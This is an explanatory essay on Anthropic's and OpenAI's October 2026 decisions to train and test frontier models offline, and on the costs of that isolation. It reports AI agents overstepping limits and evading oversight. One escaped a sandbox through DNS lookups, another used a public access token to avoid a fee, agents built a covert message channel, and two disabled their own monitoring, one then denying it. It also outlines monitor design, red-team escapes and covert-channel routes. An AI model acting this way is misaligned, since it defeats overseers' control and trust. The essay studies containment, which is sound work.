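Limiting what a system may say blocks good answers along with bad ones. Limiting what it can reach also has drawbacks, and Anthropic and OpenAI accepted some of them in October 2026. They blocked the models they were testing or training from reaching live websites but kept the machines connected for other purposes, so neither company built an air gap.

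### What the two companies decided

Anthropic announced its decision to cut off live internet access in the same 9 October report that described its models' false police tip and other unintended actions. Search Engine Journal reports that the company extended the cutoff to all internal evaluations. According to The Tribune, the restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them.

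The decision covers tests, not training, so it isn't really a rule about self-learning systems. It also wouldn't have prevented every incident in the report. In one case, a company researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for internal work when the model found that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token. The model used a token to query the agency's database without paying the usual fee. Anthropic is still reviewing transcripts from internal use and training, and may find reasons to widen the restriction.

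The policy OpenAI announced on 23 October covers frontier training and, as quoted by Engadget, "most evaluation". OpenAI will keep it until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't said what those safeguards would have to achieve. Anthropic's condition is hardly more precise. Each company will therefore judge for itself whether it has met its condition, and the drawbacks of isolation give each a reason to be lenient.

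OpenAI stated more exactly what its boundary has to prevent. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, quotes the company's aim of always being able to stop a frontier model from gaining "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". Read literally, this would allow a model to reach only one or two outside services. OpenAI has been stricter in practice. It stopped training its most capable models for eleven days even though the model that got out on 20 September had only limited access, which it used to question a chatbot.

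IANS's *Rogue AI threat* says the boundary must also hold against an agent that makes sustained and sophisticated attempts to cross it. By that standard, giving the agent no permitted way out isn't enough. In an 18 November overview of its safeguards, OpenAI still listed sandboxed environments as its way of containing models during research, and neither company appears to have restored live access by then.

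### How offline training works

OpenAI collects web pages, stores copies and builds an index of them. When an agent in training searches, the search tool returns a list of stored pages from this index, and the browser opens the copy the agent chooses. The agent also has a code environment and tools for operating a computer, all inside the same boundary. The rest of the training works as it would with the live web.

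A stored copy is enough for a page that the agent only reads, but an application has to respond. OpenAI therefore uses simulated online environments as well as stored pages. If the agent submits a form in a simulated environment, the simulation can reply, but no outside organisation receives anything.

OpenAI now lets agents communicate only with other agents it has authorised. In July, agents turned a shared package service into a message board, and the rule is meant to limit them to the channels OpenAI intends. The rule alone can't close a covert channel such as the one through the processor's cache.

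Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* lists several layers of protection that enforce the boundary: restricted containers, lightweight virtual machines, identity controls, traffic filters, a network divided into segments, and systems that stop a run when they detect dangerous activity. This is network isolation rather than an air gap, since some outside connections remain.

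OpenAI was already training offline before the September escape, although some coverage presents offline training as its response. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, OpenAI writes that the model found a way "outside of this offline world" and that the company then strengthened its containment. The escape is therefore evidence about offline training itself, not only about the methods it replaced.

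The escape also began with a weakness specific to stored pages. According to Diario TI, the agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and its search tool returned nothing useful. The sandbox blocked its attempts to contact outside search engines, but the agent then found that the sandbox's DNS service (the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses) forwarded lookups outside, and it used them to pass questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers and limited lookups to approved names and types.

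A store of pages will often lack something that a task needs. If each task depends on ten particular pages and the developer has stored 95% of the required pages, with the gaps falling at random, all ten pages will be there for only about 60% of tasks (0.95^10). Raising the coverage to 99% increases that to about 90%. The developer can find the unsolvable tasks before training by checking whether each answer is in the store. It can also reward an agent for reporting that an answer is missing, which would give the agent less reason to look for it elsewhere.

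### OpenAI's attacks on its own boundary

After the September escape, OpenAI had teams of agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. The agents' goals included reaching an outside server, crossing an internal security boundary, and passing information between environments that were supposed to be separate. TechCentral.ie reports that the campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

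OpenAI says the agents found incorrect settings and previously unknown software flaws. They combined several flaws to escape virtual machines and moved from one system to another. They found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on, though OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws unknown today.

The falling number of discoveries is encouraging but hard to interpret, because either the flaws or the agents' ideas may have been running out. One way to tell is to compare two teams that search separately. If teams A and B each find 20 flaws and ten are the same, B has found half of A's flaws, and so probably about half of all the flaws. That puts the total at about 40, with ten still undiscovered. But teams built on the same model tend to try the same ideas, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

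OpenAI's most reassuring claim is that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors. But Business Standard reported that the agents did gain limited internet access through almost all the remaining services, so OpenAI is claiming only that it would notice an escape. Even after the monitors noticed the agent on 20 September, it carried on for more than two hours.

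Monitoring may also miss some activity. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches all attempts to get round its security, TechCentral.ie reports. On 22 October, however, METR and Redwood Research said that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the fixes, according to Diario TI.

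Two OpenAI agents also weakened their own monitoring in early October, during internal programming tasks. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that one switched off alerts to the security team, while the other removed its monitoring module and then denied doing so. OpenAI concluded that both had treated ordinary programming instructions as permission to make these changes. The agents were working for staff, not training, so the cases don't refute the claim about training, but they suggest that a monitor should run where the agent it watches can't edit it.

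OpenAI now requires attacks of this kind as part of the safety case (the argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead) for frontier training and evaluation. It has also sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Diario TI points out that public records of these flaws and fixes support part of OpenAI's account but can't show that the whole arrangement works.

### The costs of offline training

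Stored pages go out of date, but this hardly matters when an agent is learning how to search, because it can practise comparing train times on last year's timetable. A fixed store also keeps the correct answer the same between attempts, while a live page can change. Staleness matters more in tests of whether a model can find recent information.

Isolation probably harms practice with applications more. On a live site, an agent may find an expired login, a new page layout, or a form that rejects a valid address. A simulation includes only the difficulties its makers thought of. IANS reports that OpenAI considers live connections useful for teaching web-based skills. The company has a strong interest in those skills because it builds models for agents such as Dots, which browse the web and operate apps for their users.

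Moving a public evaluation offline also makes its scores harder to compare. If Anthropic tests a model on stored pages and a competitor uses the live web, the difference between their scores may come from the pages rather than the models. A developer that drops the evaluation instead has no score to compare.

Isolation also delays software updates, and a flaw found during OpenAI's campaign shows the risk. The flaw, in the widely used compression library Brotli, could let an attacker run code on a computer by sending it malicious compressed data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a vulnerability, but released no new version until 21 October. The next day, researchers at the security company Imperva reported that they had used the flaw to run code on an unpatched version of Node.js, a common program for running web services.

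An isolated network that takes a week to approve updates would leave such a flaw open for that week. Outsiders would have trouble reaching it, but an agent inside the network might not. Keeping news of the flaw out of the stored web pages wouldn't help much, since OpenAI's agents discovered this one themselves.

Research also depends on frequent changes. In its 2024 account of its research infrastructure, OpenAI described automatic checks on changes that usually happened several times a day, and called exceptions with compensating controls "vital" in some cases. Security staff have to watch another connection for every exception, but if they refuse too many, researchers have to wait for software they could previously have downloaded in seconds.

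OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model to produce output. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as an average additional burden of 20% on "aspects of training". The increase for a whole training run is smaller, because a run also spends computing power on adjusting the weights. If inference took up 70% of a run's computing, monitoring all of it would add 14% (0.2 × 70%) to the total.

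OpenAI's monitoring has several stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious sessions to more expensive AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and its available reasoning. The cost therefore depends heavily on how many sessions the detectors flag. Suppose the detectors add 5% to the cost of every session and an investigation costs three times as much as the session itself. If the detectors flag 5% of sessions, monitoring adds 20% to the total cost (5% + 0.05 × 300%). If they flag 10%, it adds 35%. OpenAI hasn't published this breakdown, so these figures are hypothetical, but they show why the cost varies so much between workloads.

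A developer who trained on the live internet would need monitoring even more, so it isn't strictly a cost of isolation. OpenAI uses both because each can fail. The August rules require monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. This requirement covers only models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model, although the false police tip came from a small model.

The delays may have cost more than the computing. In August OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Many workloads for its Astra model also had to wait for the new environments, although safety and alignment work got priority. The eleven-day pause in September added to these delays.

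Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, a red-teaming campaign of 300 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million. A company that spends billions on computing can easily afford either, and is more likely to object to a delay of weeks while a competitor keeps training.

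### Adler's objection to a true air gap

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would practically require research teams to live inside them, "in Iowa" or wherever they were. He also doubted that the added safety would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

The first part of the objection is strong against a strict air gap. Researchers start runs, read the results and change the settings many times a day, and under Shirey's definition a person would have to carry each command and result across the gap. A developer with data centres in several places would need a team at each, and most of OpenAI's thousands of researchers could not simply move.

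The objection applies much less to what OpenAI did. Clubic reports that researchers still direct their experiments remotely, while the models have access only to the offline environment. The security engineer who complained about his critics in September also called sandboxing a tractable problem, though not a simple one. The October policy is consistent with that, since OpenAI went through months of engineering and several failures before it had a boundary it was willing to train behind.

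A developer could also go further than OpenAI, without moving all its staff to Iowa, by connecting its research office to a data centre over a private line. Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty* summarises a conference talk in which the cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan calls for power grids, waterworks and other critical systems to use private lines of the kind that once linked banks. He answers the objection that this would cost too much by saying that power companies have so much unused optical fibre that they rent it out. But every computer in the developer's research office would also have to stay off the internet, or a worm could get in through the private line, as one did through the consultant's line at Davis-Besse.

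SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure and blocked internet connections from internal systems by default. These measures, along with limits on which employees could see a project, were mainly meant to keep competitors and spies from stealing its technology. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work under, and that OpenAI later refined them. Their complaint was about secrecy rather than air-gapping, but researchers who had to visit a separate room to see their own results would probably make a similar one.

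Adler's doubt about a company acting alone is harder to answer. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their restrictions two weeks apart, so neither acted entirely alone, but they restricted different things and neither has promised to continue if competitors go back to the live web. If offline training makes browsing agents noticeably worse, a developer that ignores the precaution will have the better product, and the original rule against internet access lapsed for the same reason.

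### Stricter rules elsewhere

A data diode is the usual compromise when an owner wants a stronger barrier than a firewall but still needs some data to pass. A common design uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving side has no light source on that fibre, so changing its software cannot make it send anything back.

Ordinary internet connections don't work over a diode because the receiver can't reply. Normally, it confirms each part of a file and asks again for anything missing. Without those replies, the sender has to send extra data in advance. A terabyte divided into packets of 1,000 bytes makes a billion packets. If the line loses one packet in a million, about 1,000 go missing. Sending everything twice reduces the expected number of missing packets to 0.001, provided the losses are independent, but halves the speed. Real losses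 often come in bursts, so engineers usually spread the repeats out.

A diode pointing outwards would let researchers anywhere watch the measurements from an AI training run, but they couldn't adjust or stop the run, so somebody at the data centre would have to respond to an alarm. A diode pointing inwards could deliver web pages and instructions but would return no results. Installing one of each restores a two-way link. An agent could then write a question into its measurements, and if any program outside answered automatically, the reply could come back through the inward diode.

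One of the best-known rules of this kind, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, keeps reactor safety systems either isolated or able only to send data. The commission's 2009 regulation sets a general requirement that plants protect important digital systems from cyberattack. The one-way restriction comes from its 2010 guidance, which divides a plant's systems into security levels and lets data flow only outwards from the two most protected levels.

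A reactor suits this arrangement much better than a training cluster. Its safety systems do the same job for decades and need very little new data, and the operators already work on the site. Vaughan would also forbid installing AI inside the isolated networks, because an air gap protects against an AI outside it but not against one that the owner runs within it. AI developers would find this rule even harder to follow.

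The most detailed standard for AI itself comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. The lowest level should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The paper describes such an operation as the work of up to 1,000 experts over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

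Nevo and colleagues recommend that developers seeking the highest security level use completely isolated networks for training and research, and physically limit how fast data can leave any network that holds the weights. A line limited to a million bits a second would take about six months to transmit a two-terabyte model, but could still carry researchers' measurements. Nevo and colleagues thought developers could not yet reach this level and would probably need help from national security agencies. Their standard is meant to prevent theft, so a developer could meet much of it while an agent inside the network was still learning bad habits, though the isolation would also help contain that agent.

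Singapore tried large-scale separation with government work computers rather than AI systems. In 2016 the government announced that it would block web browsing on the work computers of about 100,000 public servants, who would have to use other devices to go online. Many complained about the inconvenience. The public hospitals did not adopt the measure at the time.

In June and July 2018, attackers copied the personal details of 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public healthcare institutions. They also took the medication records of about 160,000 of those patients, including the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong. Teo Chee Hean, then deputy prime minister, said that separating the hospitals' computers from the web could have disrupted the attack and should already have been done.

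This is plausible because the attackers had controlled infected computers over the internet. But the official inquiry also found that staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks before they raised the alarm, and nobody can know whether separation alone would have been enough. After the attack, the hospitals cut off web browsing, and the health ministry soon reported longer waits for patients. It planned to test a virtual browser, which opens web pages on a separate server and shows staff only a picture of them. OpenAI has also tried to preserve the use of the web without a live connection, but it gives its agents a stored copy instead of a picture of the live page.

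### Trained offline, released online

Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers want agents that work on live websites, but a model trained entirely offline may not encounter one until after its release. OpenAI's reason for treating development and release differently is that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training, and researchers deliberately test them under difficult conditions, so a released model should be safer to connect.

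An agent trained offline may have learned its habits where mistakes had no consequences. In a simulation, it can submit the same form ten times without bothering anyone. If the grader checks only whether the form went through, the agent does not learn to avoid the other nine submissions. Training on a live website would not fix this unless someone complained and the developer changed the reward. Offline training therefore has to penalise actions that would do harm outside the simulation, and the complete record of each session makes this easier. Anthropic is extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use, the areas where the October cases arose.

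Offline tests will also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 web tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of including at least one such case. If customers give the model ten million tasks a day, it will do the same thing about 100 times a day on other people's websites.

A developer could reduce this risk by giving a finished model live access in stages. The first stage could be limited to a few sites whose owners have agreed to take part, with a person watching every session. OpenAI's policy doesn't rule this out, because it covers most evaluation but not all. The early stages would reveal common mistakes that the simulations had missed, but they would involve far too few tasks to find the one-in-100,000 case. The developer would still have to monitor the model after release.
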